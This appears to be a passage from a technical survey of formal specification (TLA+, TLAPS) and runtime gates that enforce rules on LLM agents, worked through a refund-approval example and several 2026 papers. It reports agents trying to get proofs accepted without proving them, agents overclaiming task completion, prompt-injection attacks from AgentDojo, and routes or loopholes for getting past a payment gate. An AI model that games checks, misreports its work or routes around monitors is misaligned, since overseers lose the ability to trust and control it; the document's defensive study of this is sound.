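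An obligation that a back end fails to prove may still be true. The solver may have run out of time, or the engineer may have forgotten to list a fact. Unlike TLC, TLAPS doesn't produce a run that breaks the rule. It relies on a person to guide the proof, usually by dividing a difficult step into easier ones (Merz, 2025, *The TLA+ Proof System*).

Cheng and colleagues describe what can happen without that division. GPT-6 Astra was trying to prove that a method of running database transactions gives the same results as running them one at a time. It found a promising argument and proved the supporting lemmas. But it then asked an SMT solver to prove, as one obligation, that every step preserves the invariant. Committing one transaction can force others to abort and change the history, the locks and the conflict flags, so the proof needed many separate cases. Astra submitted the same obligation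 repeatedly, and the solver never proved it.

### When a manager can withdraw an approval

The state that broke the induction, with R17 checked but not approved, is also state 4 of the counterexample that TLC found after the engineer added `Revoke`. In the original module the agent can't reach this state, so a stronger invariant solves the problem. With `Revoke`, the agent does reach it and the system can pay an unapproved refund, so no invariant can make the proof succeed. When an induction step fails, the engineer therefore has to find out whether the system can reach the state where it failed.

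The repaired version adds `r \in approved` to the guard of `Pay(r)`. Its proof is shorter than the original one:

```
THEOREM Spec => PayOnlyApproved
<1>1. [Next]_vars => [(paid' \ paid) \subseteq approved]_vars
      BY DEF Next, Approve, Check, Pay, Revoke, vars
<1>2. QED
      BY <1>1, PTL DEF Spec, PayOnlyApproved
```

`PayOnlyApproved` requires each newly paid refund to be approved when the payment step begins. Approvals, checks, withdrawals and stuttering steps leave `paid` unchanged, so they satisfy the property. A payment can add only r, and the guard requires r to be approved. The proof needs no auxiliary invariant and doesn't use `Init`, because the payment step is safe in any state.

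The proof becomes harder again if an outside bank moves the money, because the shop may then have to reserve the approval before it pays. Suppose `reserved` is the set of refunds marked as "being paid". `Pay(r)` now tests only whether r is in `reserved`, so the engineer has to prove the auxiliary invariant `reserved ⊆ approved`. The invariant holds at the start because both sets are empty. Reserving a refund preserves it because the shop reserves only approved refunds, and revoking an approval preserves it because `Revoke` cannot act on a reserved refund. If someone later adds a second way to revoke approvals without this condition, the proof of that step will fail.

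### What liveness and refinement proofs add

Besides invariants, a liveness proof needs fairness assumptions and an argument that the system makes progress. Suppose the bank keeps a set, `accepted`, of refunds that it has agreed to pay, and `Transfer(r)` moves r from `accepted` to `paid`. To prove that the bank eventually pays every refund it accepts, the engineer first establishes three facts:

- While r is in `accepted`, every step either leaves it there or moves it to `paid`.
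- A `Transfer(r)` step puts r in `paid`.
- `Transfer(r)` is possible whenever r is in `accepted`.

If the bank is weakly fair to `Transfer(r)`, it can't leave that action possible forever without performing it, so it eventually pays r. When a refund must go through several stages, the engineer also needs a measure that keeps decreasing, such as the refund's place in a queue.

A weaker fairness assumption is that the bank eventually makes some transfer whenever one is possible. This is enough in a model with two refunds, each of which can enter `accepted` only once, because only R17 remains after the bank has paid R18. But if new refunds keep arriving forever, the bank can always pay a newer one and never pay R17. TLC would therefore find no violation with two refunds, even though the general theorem is false under this assumption.

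The earlier step-by-step comparison of `Refund` with the manager's smaller module, `PayApproved`, was an informal refinement proof. To mechanise it in TLAPS, the engineer proves that the initial states match and that every step of `Refund` from a state satisfying `Inv` is either a step of `PayApproved` or leaves `approved` and `paid` unchanged. She can reuse the proof of `Inv`. If `PayApproved` included a fairness condition, she would also need a liveness proof that `Refund` satisfies it.

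Refinement is much harder to prove when the two specifications describe the system differently. One of Cheng and colleagues' tasks is to prove that the specification of Wildfire, a protocol that keeps a computer's processors consistent about the contents of memory, refines the official memory rules for the Alpha processor. The proof has to connect each value a processor reads to the write that produced it or to the initial memory, and find a permitted order for overlapping operations. None of the AI models tested completed the proof. The two strongest, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, identified the need to record histories and orderings but couldn't find the invariants to connect these to the memory rules.

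### How to judge a claimed proof

TLAPS's *The example*, another tutorial page, sets the basic standard that checking a proof verifies the theorem only if the proof contains no unjustified claims. A success message on someone else's screen is weaker evidence than such a check. AI agents sometimes try to get a proof accepted without proving the theorem. Cheng and colleagues designed their acceptance checks with this in mind, but the checks also catch honest mistakes. Someone judging a proof of the refund rule should do the following.

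1. Read the theorem and every definition it uses. `Init => PaidIsApproved` looks much like the refund theorem but covers only the first state. A correct theorem about a module without `Revoke` also says nothing about a shop where managers withdraw approvals. The tests for misleading passes in TLC are still necessary too, because a theorem can be true only because the agent never pays.

2. List the assumptions, which TLA+ marks with `ASSUME` or `AXIOM`, and decide who makes each one true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a single false assumption can make every theorem provable. Legitimate assumptions also limit a result. When Cheng and colleagues prepared the MongoDB specification, they found that three settings existed only in the model checker's configuration file, and they had to write them out as assumptions.

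3. Search for omitted steps. TLA+ lets an author write `PROOF OMITTED` in place of a proof, which is useful in a draft. Cheng and colleagues added a strict mode to TLAPS that treats missing and omitted steps as errors.

4. Follow every lemma back to its own proof. TLAPS can accept a theorem that cites a lemma even though the lemma's proof is missing or has failed. Cheng and colleagues accept a theorem only if every lemma it depends on, directly or through other lemmas, also has a complete proof.

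5. Ask which programs the result relies on. For the refund proof these are TLAPS and its back ends, and any of them could contain a bug. Cheng and colleagues found that TLAPS expanded one nested definition in the MongoDB specification incorrectly, and they rewrote the definition to avoid the problem. The claim should therefore give the version of each tool.

6. Run the proof again on a clean machine. Start with the original specification and freshly installed tools, and copy over only the proof. This prevents an altered specification, a modified checker or a stored result from affecting the outcome.

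### Four agent systems and their evidence

Papers about agent systems often use the language of proof, but their evidence varies. Of the four systems below, Agent-C, the guard by Kamath and colleagues, and Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol have appeared earlier. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that keeps a tamper-evident log of what agents do on someone's own computer. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) presents monitors that check rules about past events across several agents.

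| Paper | Kind of evidence | Main claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Informal argument, plus tests | Five invariants hold, including that the log only grows | The program's code is correct |
| Kamath and colleagues | Pen-and-paper proof | Every tool call that the guard returns keeps to the rules | No other process changes the tools' data |
| Fernandez | Bounded model check | Selected properties hold in a small model | The bounds and a simplified risk score |
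| Bollig | Mechanised proof | The monitor computes the correct value of each formula | The running code matches the definitions in the proof |

Zhang describes his arguments as "proof sketches rather than machine-checked proofs". He calls PunkGo a "verified kernel", but he assumes that its code is correct and leaves machine-checked verification to future work. His sketch for the completeness invariant has a gap. Under this invariant, every action that the agent has the permissions and "energy" budget to take gets a log entry. But PunkGo checks a report's format after checking the budget, and Zhang states that a failure at any stage leaves no entry. An agent that runs a permitted command and then submits a badly formatted report would therefore leave no record, which contradicts the invariant.

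Zhang's completeness test submitted 15 permitted actions and 5 forbidden ones, and PunkGo handled all 20 as he expected. None of the 20 was a report of a command the agent had run. A mechanised proof would have required a separate argument for the case where the format check fails, and that argument couldn't have succeeded.

Kamath and colleagues prove by hand that if a run complies with the rules so far, adding a call that their guard returns keeps it compliant. They show that wherever the algorithm can return a call, that call has already passed the Z3 solver's check. A further theorem covers only whole runs that end normally. A run that ends with the error marker may still be missing a required call, such as one that closes a file. Their assumption that no other process changes the tools' data would fail at the refund desk, where a manager can withdraw an approval between the guard's check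 and the payment.

Fernandez says that his results don't prove correctness for unlimited runs, but in the same appendix he claims that one liveness property does hold for them: the system can't keep admitting an agent that persistently sends too many requests. He reasons that the count of an agent's requests never falls, so an agent that has crossed the threshold stays above it. This is true of his model, but the argument doesn't apply to the real system, which counts requests within a time window and so lets an agent lower its count by waiting.

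Bollig has the strongest kind of evidence of the four. He used the proof assistant Lean 4 to check a theorem that the value a monitor computes at each event matches the formula's formal meaning at that event. He notes that the proof leaves out the finite tables that a real monitor stores, the code that evaluates formulas, and the limits on the monitor's size. The working version is a Python program, so the theorem covers its algorithm but not its code.

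The theorem also covers only events that the deciding agent could know about. If a manager has withdrawn an approval but the message has not yet arrived, the monitor can correctly report that the latest message received is an approval. The shop would then pay a refund that the manager no longer approved, even though the proof contains no error.

### What "specified in TLA+" tells a reader

A claim that a system is "specified in TLA+" is weaker than any of these. It means only that someone has described the system in a language with an exact meaning. The description may not include the property the reader cares about. Even if it does, the author may never have run TLC, let alone written a proof.

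Such a specification can easily be wrong. While preparing their collection, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in specifications of real systems and protocols, even though most of the specifications in the collection had already been heavily model-checked. They had fixed 35 of the problems by the time they wrote the paper.

A published specification is still useful because readers can check it for the ordering rule, add the rule if it is missing, and run TLC with two refunds and a manager who withdraws approvals. If the specification isn't public, readers have only the author's word that it exists.

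## Making the running agent obey the rule

The refund module assumes that the system never pays an unchecked refund, so software has to enforce this. The usual design is a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate compares each proposed call with the run so far and refuses any call that would break the rule. The part of the gate that tracks the run is called a monitor.

### A monitor for "approve before pay"

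Take the strictest version of the shop's rule, in which each payment of R17 needs a granted approval that nobody has withdrawn and no earlier payment has used. A monitor for this rule doesn't have to store the trace. It only has to remember whether R17 has a usable approval and whether the agent has already broken the rule:

| Current state | `granted(R17)` | `revoked(R17)` | `pay(R17)` | Any other event |
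|---|---|---|---|---|
| no approval | approved | no approval | broken | no approval |
| approved | approved | no approval | no approval | approved |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

This is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and exactly one next state for each event. It starts in "no approval". Here it is on a good trace and a bad one:

| Trace | State after each event |
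|---|---|
| approve R17, granted R17, pay R17 | no approval, approved, no approval |
| approve R17, granted R17, pay R17, pay R17 | no approval, approved, no approval, broken |

Calling the approval tool changes nothing, because the tool may still deny approval. The first payment uses up the approval, so the second payment breaks the rule.

A monitor that only observes would report the second payment only after the agent had made it. A gate instead runs the automaton on the proposed call before the tool runs. If the next state would be "broken", the gate blocks the call and leaves the automaton in its old state, because no payment took place.

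Software can build such an automaton from a formula. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to label each state, by whether the trace so far satisfies or violates the formula and whether that verdict can still change. In the refund automaton, "broken" is a permanent violation, while the other two states satisfy the rule for now. Under the rule that the agent must close every file it opens, an open file is a violation for now, because the agent can still close it. A gate should refuse only calls that lead to a permanent violation, or the agent could never open a file.

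The time needed to build the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. The alternative is to rewrite the formula after each event so that it describes what remains to be checked. For `¬pay weak until granted`, a call to the approval tool leaves the formula unchanged, a granted approval turns it into "true", and an early payment turns it into "false". In experiments by Winkler and colleagues, rewriting handled 18 per cent more problems than automata, and running both in parallel handled about 30 per cent more. Where both methods finished, automata were about twice as fast. The shop's rule needs only three states, so the choice matters only if the shop joins many rules into one large formula. Keeping the rules separate avoids building a large automaton and lets the operator see which rule a call would break.

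### One copy of the monitor for each refund

The automaton above tracks only R17. To cover every refund, the gate keeps a table with one state per refund number. When an event concerns a refund, the gate updates only that refund's entry. A number missing from the table counts as "no approval", so the gate can delete R17's entry once the agent has paid R17 or the manager has withdrawn the approval. This keeps only live approvals in the table. A rule against paying the same refund twice needs more memory, because the gate has to keep a record of every refund the agent has ever paid.

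A rule can easily omit the refund number. Xiao and colleagues' example refund contract checks whether an approval has occurred, but not which refund it was for. As printed, it would accept "approve R18, pay R17". A shop could add the missing condition, because their language can compare an argument with a remembered value.

AgentLTL makes the copies automatically. It collects the relevant values from the trace, substitutes each one into the rule and checks the resulting formulas separately. This doesn't work for a limit of £1,000 on a day's refunds, because checking that limit requires adding the refunds together. ContrAgent, the system built by Xiao and colleagues, keeps such totals in counters outside the automaton. Before each step it checks whether the total is within the limit and passes only a yes or no to the automaton, which therefore stays finite.

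Some rules compare numbers from different steps, such as "each refund must be smaller than the one before". Winkler and colleagues note that monitoring becomes undecidable when a logic allows arbitrary arithmetic of this kind, which means no algorithm can always determine whether a violation has become unavoidable. The problem can still be solved for many particular rules.

### What a gate can and cannot enforce

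In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties. The monitor sees only the steps so far, so if it stops one run, it would also stop every other run that begins with the same steps. Any property it enforces must therefore forbid all of those runs, which means that a finite part of the run already shows the violation. Such a monitor can't enforce "The agent eventually pays every approved refund", because the agent could still pay an outstanding refund later in the run.

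A monitor that can only stop a run also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, if the agent must pay every approved refund within five days, the monitor can't make the agent meet the deadline, because it can't stop time or make the payment itself.

A monitor that can change the sequence of actions can enforce more rules than one that can only stop the run. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can drop actions and insert new ones, which they called edit automata. Suppose the shop requires every session to contain either no payment or a payment together with its log entry. After the payment alone, the session violates the rule, but it satisfies the rule once the log entry is added. A monitor that can only stop the run must either block the payment, which also prevents every valid session that includes one, or allow it and risk that the log entry never comes.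 An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the agent proposes the log entry, then release both.

Delaying actions is awkward with a language model, which normally needs the result of one call before it chooses the next. A gate that holds a payment has to return something, such as "payment held", and must not report that the bank has paid. It can't usefully delay a lookup, because the agent needs the answer to continue. Inserting actions is dangerous for a different reason: a gate that inserted the missing approval before every payment would satisfy the refund formula but leave the shop with no control over its money.

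When a required action is missing, ContrAgent relies on the model to perform it. If a rule requires a log entry directly after each payment, the gate sends the model an instruction to write one and blocks any other call until the model does. If the model ends the session instead, the gate can only report the violation. An engineer can choose to block a forbidden call, redirect it to a safer one or pass it to a person.

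Refusing a call in the middle of a procedure may also leave the system in an inconsistent state, as Elkoussy and Perez warn. If the refund desk cancels a replacement parcel and then pays the customer, refusing the payment after the cancellation leaves the customer with neither the parcel nor the money. The gate should therefore check the approval before the desk cancels the parcel and again before it pays.

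### Every route to the payment

A gate in front of the payment tool is useless if the agent can move the money another way. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by calling an action "closed" if every available way to produce an equivalent effect either goes through the same check or is denied.

To apply this test, the engineer lists everything that could cause money to leave the shop's account. Besides the payment tool, the list might include a general command line, a browser logged in to the bank, a second agent with its own payment tool, and a tool that issues store credit. It might also include a tool that edits order records, if a nightly program pays whatever the records show as due. She then has to put each route behind the gate or remove it. The most reliable way is to keep the bank's password in the payment service, so that no program the agent controls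 can use it.

Li and colleagues' system, SpecHarness, limits its guarantee that nothing bypasses its check to actions that have passed such an audit. For other actions on isolated channels, it inspects the result afterwards. This may be enough for a file the agent has written, but it is too late to stop a bank transfer.

The record of approvals needs the same protection, because an agent that can edit the record can unlock any payment. SpecHarness lets an agent propose that a requirement has been met, but records it as met only on evidence from a designated checker. Results from Li and colleagues show why the agent's own claim is not enough. They ran agents built on seven language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on the 87 tasks of the SkillsBench benchmark. The agents claimed to have completed the work 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than they passed the official tests.

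Agent-C's tests have a weakness of this kind. Some of the rules require the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it, and Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record the confirmation. A trace containing this call shows that the agent reported a confirmation, not that the customer gave one. A record of the customer pressing a button would be better evidence.

### Keeping the check and the payment together

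In the model checker's counterexample, a manager withdrew an approval after the agent checked it but before the agent made the payment. The same thing can happen with a gate such as Agent-C, after the gate allows a tool call but before the tool takes effect.

One way to close the gap is to give each approval record a version number. The gate reads that R17's approval is at version 3 and sends the payment service the instruction "pay R17 if its approval is still at version 3". The service compares the versions and commits the payment in one transaction, so it refuses the payment if the approval was withdrawn after the gate read it. SpecHarness similarly stores the versions of everything a result depended on and marks the result as stale if any of them changes. The refund amount should be among these dependencies, so that an approval for £40 doesn't cover a payment of £400.

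Even without a manager, the agent can cause the same problem by sending two payments for R17 at once. If the gate checks both calls before recording either, both appear to have an unused approval. The gate has to check one call and record it as under way before it checks the next. If the payment times out, the approval should stay marked as used until the bank confirms that no money moved.

### Agent-C: a solver query before every call

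Agent-C doesn't build an automaton. It writes the trace, the proposed call and the rules as one logical formula and passes it to the Z3 solver. Suppose the agent has approved R18 and now proposes to pay R17. In simplified notation, the solver receives this:

```
step 0 is approve(R18), with result "recorded"
step 1 is pay(R17)
for every step t that is pay(r), some earlier step
    is approve(r), with result "recorded"
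```

The last condition requires step 0 to be an approval of R17, but step 0 is an approval of R18. No trace satisfies all three conditions, so Agent-C rejects the payment. The rule applies to every r, so one rule covers all refunds. The solver can fill in any steps after the proposed call, so Agent-C doesn't reject a call over a requirement that a later call could still meet.

How Agent-C handles a rejected call depends on the model. With open-weight models, whose internals are public, it has access to the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It can therefore discard just the tokens of the rejected call and have the model generate another, with a penalty on repeating the same mistake. Commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. In both cases, it runs a call only if the solver finds the formula satisfiable,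 so it blocks the call if the query is inconclusive. If the model uses up its attempts, Agent-C puts an error message in the context instead of running a tool. The agent can then try something else, such as asking the customer for an email address.

Kamath and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. They used its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 hostile tasks for each setting, in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with two other guards. AgentSpec applies hand-written rules when certain events occur, while DynaGuard asks a second language model whether the agent is following the written policy. The table shows the retail results in per cent:

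| Model and guard | Followed policy, ordinary tasks | Completed task within policy, ordinary tasks | Followed policy, hostile tasks | Did the harm requested, hostile tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guard | 93.0 | 76.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5, no guard | 91.9 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no guard | 37.7 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 13.7 |
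| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 66.7 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 98.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 0 |

Across all tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the policy from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The paper also reports that the share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Its detailed tables, weighted by the number of tasks, instead give a rise from about 66 to 69 per cent for Claude and from about 61 to 64 per cent for GPT-5. The gain is therefore about three points either way for Claude and a little smaller than reported for GPT-5.

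A guard that refuses calls helps agents finish their work partly because a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so an agent that took a forbidden shortcut got no credit. Agent-C wasn't always ahead on this measure. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, agents completed 38.7 per cent with AgentSpec and 35.8 per cent with Agent-C. The researchers didn't run AgentSpec or DynaGuard with Claude or GPT-5, so the table doesn't show how those guards would do with a stronger model.

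The 100 per cent scores mean that the agents followed the rules as the researchers had written them. A guard that refuses every violation of a set of rules should score 100 per cent against those rules, so the result mainly shows that the software works. It is little evidence that the rules capture the shop's policy, since the generated rules that let an identified customer open someone else's details also scored 100 per cent. The unguarded scores come from models released in 2025.

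The guard slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, the average ordinary task took 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard. Reprompting the model after a rejection is less efficient than letting Agent-C discard only the rejected part. With the smaller Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, reprompting used about 600 output tokens per call to the agent, compared with 359, and lowered the completion rate from 42.1 to 36.5 per cent.

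### ContrAgent: separating the agent's faults from its surroundings'

A refund agent can break a rule because something else failed first, such as an approval service returning an invalid answer. Each ContrAgent rule is therefore an assume-guarantee contract made of two formulas. The assumption describes what the agent's environment must provide, such as valid answers from the approval service. The guarantee describes what the agent must do as long as the assumption holds. ContrAgent monitors the two separately, so its report shows which one failed.

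An overly broad assumption can keep an agent's violations from being counted. When ContrAgent scores a finished run, it doesn't count a contract violation against the agent if the contract's assumption was false. If the assumption is "the approval service always responds", one outage means that none of the unapproved payments in that session count against the agent. The gate is stricter during the run, because it also rejects events that permanently violate the assumption.

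Xiao and colleagues tested the gate on SOPBench, which gives customer-service agents explicit procedures in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. They ran 40 tasks in each area with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedure permits some tasks and forbids others, so a good guard has to let the first through and stop the second:

| How the agent received the procedure | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Typical extra time per task |
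|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% | – |
| In its prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Through a second model that judged each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Through ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt made the agent too cautious. When the procedure had more than nine constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18 per cent of the permitted tasks. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. ContrAgent's completion rate fell from 90 to 68 per cent with the weaker model, because a gate can't make a model more capable.

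The 98 per cent depends on which violations the agents attempted. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the same kind of contracts caught only about 75 per cent of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught 54.7 per cent of 95 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all of the misses to gaps in the contracts rather than errors in reading the traces, and even a gate that applies its rules perfectly can't stop a violation that no rule covers.

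They also replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which emails and other tool outputs contain an attacker's instructions. ContrAgent blocked any call with side effects if its target, such as a recipient's address, came from a tool output and was not among the task's legitimate targets. Across 22 models, this reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. A version with contracts learned from the attacks reduced it to 1.7 per cent, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks. Most of the attacks that the first version missed made no malicious tool call. Some, for example, only made the agent stop working.

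Replaying old runs can show which calls a gate would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done next, so the live SOPBench runs are better evidence about working agents. All of these results come from the software's developers, two of whom work for the company whose product it is based on.

### AgentLTL: scoring, warning and training

AgentLTL gives each rule a weight and scores a run by dividing the weight of the rules it satisfied by the total weight. If three rules have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a run that breaks only the second scores 0.7. Elkoussy and Perez use the same rules to measure agents, to intervene during a run and to train a model.

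The benchmark has twelve kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, requiring 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools have meaningless names and do simple arithmetic, so agents can't rely on knowledge of the subject. Seven models each attempted 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline, the agents ran freely. Under "block-and-warn", the gate blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Under "soft-block", repeated violations of the same rule ended the run.

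Block-and-warn raised the average score of five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 0.596 to 0.867, while Qwen3.5-397B, the most compliant model in the baseline, fell from 0.909 to 0.896. In the paper's table, soft-block gave three models their lowest score, although the text says four. Ending a run prevents an agent from correcting itself and completing the later steps, which also count towards the score.

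Block-and-warn suits a preferred procedure but not the refund rule, because an agent that insisted could pay an unapproved refund on its second try. Agents rarely insisted in these tests, but an attacker who knew about the loophole could tell the agent to insist. An average score is also a poor measure of compliance with a rule that allows no exceptions. If a shop gave the approval rule half the total weight, a run with an unapproved payment would score 0.5 or less, but a few such runs would barely change an average over thousands.

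A graded score is more useful for training, because a model can learn from partial improvement. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 simple examples. Half of its reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from getting the right answer and a quarter from similarity to a correct trace. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, the model's compliance score rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and its share of correct answers from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent. On the full benchmark, its share of correct answers rose from 13.4 to 57.2 per cent, and it made 9 tool calls per run instead of 50.

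The model seems to have learned something general about following a procedure. It is unclear how much of that came from the compliance score, because the other two parts of the reward also favoured good traces. A trained model would still need the gate, but the gate would block its actions less often.

### Agentproof: checking a workflow before deployment

Some developers limit an agent to the steps in a workflow graph. Each node is a step, such as a tool call or a human review, and each arrow shows what may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph from four popular agent frameworks and checks it without running the agent.

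Agentproof explores pairs made up of a node in the graph and a state of the rule's automaton. It starts with the first node and the automaton's first state, follows every arrow, and updates the automaton at each node. If the automaton reaches a violation state, the path that led there is a counterexample. Suppose the refund workflow normally goes from "approve" to "pay", but a developer has added a shortcut from "start" to "pay" for loyal customers. The check finds the shortcut even if no loyal customer appears in testing.

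This search is small because a graph with 12 nodes and an automaton with two states give at most 24 node-state pairs. Xavier and colleagues checked the structure of artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second.

The researchers tested the program on 18 workflows they had written themselves with some typical defects. Five had structural defects, such as a step with no way out, and ten lacked the human review that the researchers required. They acknowledge that these figures don't show how common such defects are in real workflows.

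The researchers also wrote 15 ordering policies, and all 15 fitted their small language for safety properties. This suggests that safety properties cover many practical rules, but the same people designed the language and chose the policies. One policy appears to be backwards. It is meant to require approval for a deployment, but its formula, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, puts the approval after the deployment. By the paper's definition of this form, the agent breaks the rule only if it deploys a second time before anyone has approved, so it can deploy once without approval and still comply.

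This mistake is easy to make because the language has no operators for the past. An optional check in Agentproof expresses the intended order better. It removes every human-review node from the graph and tests whether any path still leads to a sensitive tool. For the refund workflow, an engineer could remove "approve" and see whether "pay" is still reachable.

A pass shows only that the approval step comes first. The graph contains no refund numbers or results, so the check can't detect that the approval was for R18 or that the tool refused it. The check can also report a violation that could never happen, because it treats every branch as possible, including those the program's conditions rule out. The refund agent may call any tool at any time, so its graph has an arrow from the model straight to "pay". The check would always find a violation, so an agent like this needs a gate.

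### Several agents without a common clock

So far, every call has passed through one gate in order. If one agent approves refunds and another pays them on a different computer, their clocks may disagree and their messages may arrive late or out of order. The rule then needs a definition of "before" that doesn't depend on clocks.

In 1978, Lamport defined what it means for one event to happen before another when several agents exchange messages. Event a happened before event b if the same agent did a and then b, if a was the sending of a message and b was its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from a to b. If no chain connects them in either direction, the events are concurrent, and neither could have depended on the other.

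Causal Past Logic, developed by Bollig, builds rules on this definition. Its formulas can refer to the latest event of another agent that the deciding agent could know about. The paying agent's rule for a refund could be:

`@Approver.refund = refund ∧ @Approver((status ≠ revoked) since (status = granted))`

The first part checks that the approver's latest known state concerns the same refund. The second checks that, as far as the payer could know, the approver granted the refund and hasn't withdrawn approval since.

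To evaluate such rules, every agent keeps a vector clock, a count of the events it knows about from each agent. For each agent's latest known event, it also stores the truth values of the relevant formulas and the values of the relevant variables. Agents include this information in each message, and the receiver keeps the newer entry for each agent.

Suppose the approver grants R17 (event 1), tells the payer (event 2), withdraws the approval (event 3) and tells the payer that too (event 4). If only the first message has arrived, the payer's clock has a 2 for the approver, and the rule permits the payment. If the second message arrives first, the payer's clock has a 4, and the rule forbids the payment. When the older message finally arrives, it carries only a 2, so the payer keeps the newer information. A payer that acted on whichever message arrived last would pay the refund even though the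 approver had withdrawn the approval.

The formula also assumes that the approver deals with one refund at a time. If the approver has moved on to R18, its latest state no longer matches R17, and the rule blocks a payment that should go ahead. Bollig notes the same restriction in his example, where agents review software changes. He suggests using a separate participant for each simultaneous review, or storing data with one entry per item.

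This monitor can establish that the payer acted on the latest information it had, which is often the most that independent agents can achieve. It doesn't stop a payment made before news of a withdrawal reaches the payer. If the shop can't accept that, the payer has to reserve the approval with the approver and wait for an answer before it pays. Sending all approvals, withdrawals and payments through one service also works, because the order in which it handles them then decides which came first.

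## Checking that the software matches the specification

In the repaired refund module, `Pay(r)` checks the approval and pays in a single step. A programmer might implement it as a database lookup followed by a call to the bank, and a manager could withdraw the approval between the two. TLC would still find no violation and the TLAPS proof would still be valid, because neither tool reads the programmer's code.

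*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar fault in two-phase commit, where a coordinator commits a transaction only after every participant has reported that it is ready. The specification keeps a set of the participants that have reported. A programmer might keep a count instead, which works until one participant repeats its report after a timeout. The coordinator then counts that participant twice and commits too early. A refund desk that needs signatures from two managers would have the same fault if it accepted two signatures from the same manager.

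An engineer can check software against its specification in three ways. She can take a run of the model that breaks a rule and try it on the software. She can record what the software does and test whether the specification allows it, which is called trace validation. Or she can prove that the code refines the specification.

### Replaying counterexamples

Before the repair, TLC found the run "approve R17, check R17, revoke R17, pay R17". To replay it, the engineer writes an adapter, a small program that translates each action in the model into a call to the real software. `Approve(R17)` becomes a call to the approval tool, and `Revoke(R17)` becomes the request that the manager's screen sends. She runs the four calls on a test copy of the shop with a pretend bank. If the bank receives a payment, the software has the same fault that TLC found in the model.

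If the payment service rejects the replayed request, the software may have a protection that the model leaves out, or the replay may not have matched the timing that triggers the fault. When the fault occurs between a lookup and a bank call inside one tool, the adapter has to pause the tool between those two steps to reproduce it.

The repaired module has no counterexample to replay, but the engineer can produce counterexamples by removing guards from it. If she removes `r \in approved` from `Pay`, TLC finds the four-step run again. If she also removes `r \in checked`, TLC finds a run that starts with a payment. When she replays these runs, the real payment service should refuse the last step of each. Passing these tests doesn't show that the software is safe in other runs.

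AgentRFC, published by Zheng and Zhang in March 2026, applies this method to models of five agent protocols: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools; Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which lets agents delegate tasks to each other; the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors; ANP; and the Agent Communication Protocol. Zheng and Zhang wrote 11 security principles as invariants and checked each in a separate TLC run, so that the first violation couldn't hide the others.

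The researchers found 33 violations in the models. They then exported the counterexamples and ran 42 tests on the official software libraries of two protocols and on reference servers. Recurring problems included credentials that stay valid after their sessions end, weak enforcement of user consent, and incomplete audit records. The paper reports that the tests confirmed violations in real software but doesn't give the number, because the researchers were still disclosing some of them to the developers.

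Software can commit a "violation" while following its protocol's rules. Zheng and Zhang label each principle by whether the protocol requires it, recommends it or doesn't mention it. A2A, for example, sets no limits on what an agent may pass on when it delegates, so a violation of the principle requiring such limits is a gap in A2A's design.

### What a larger protocol study reproduced

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this work in June. The two papers share their first two authors, so the second isn't an independent check of the first. It again applied 11 checks to each of five protocols, with a limit of 12 operations per run. Any counterexample found within that limit is still valid, but a check that passed could still fail in a longer run.

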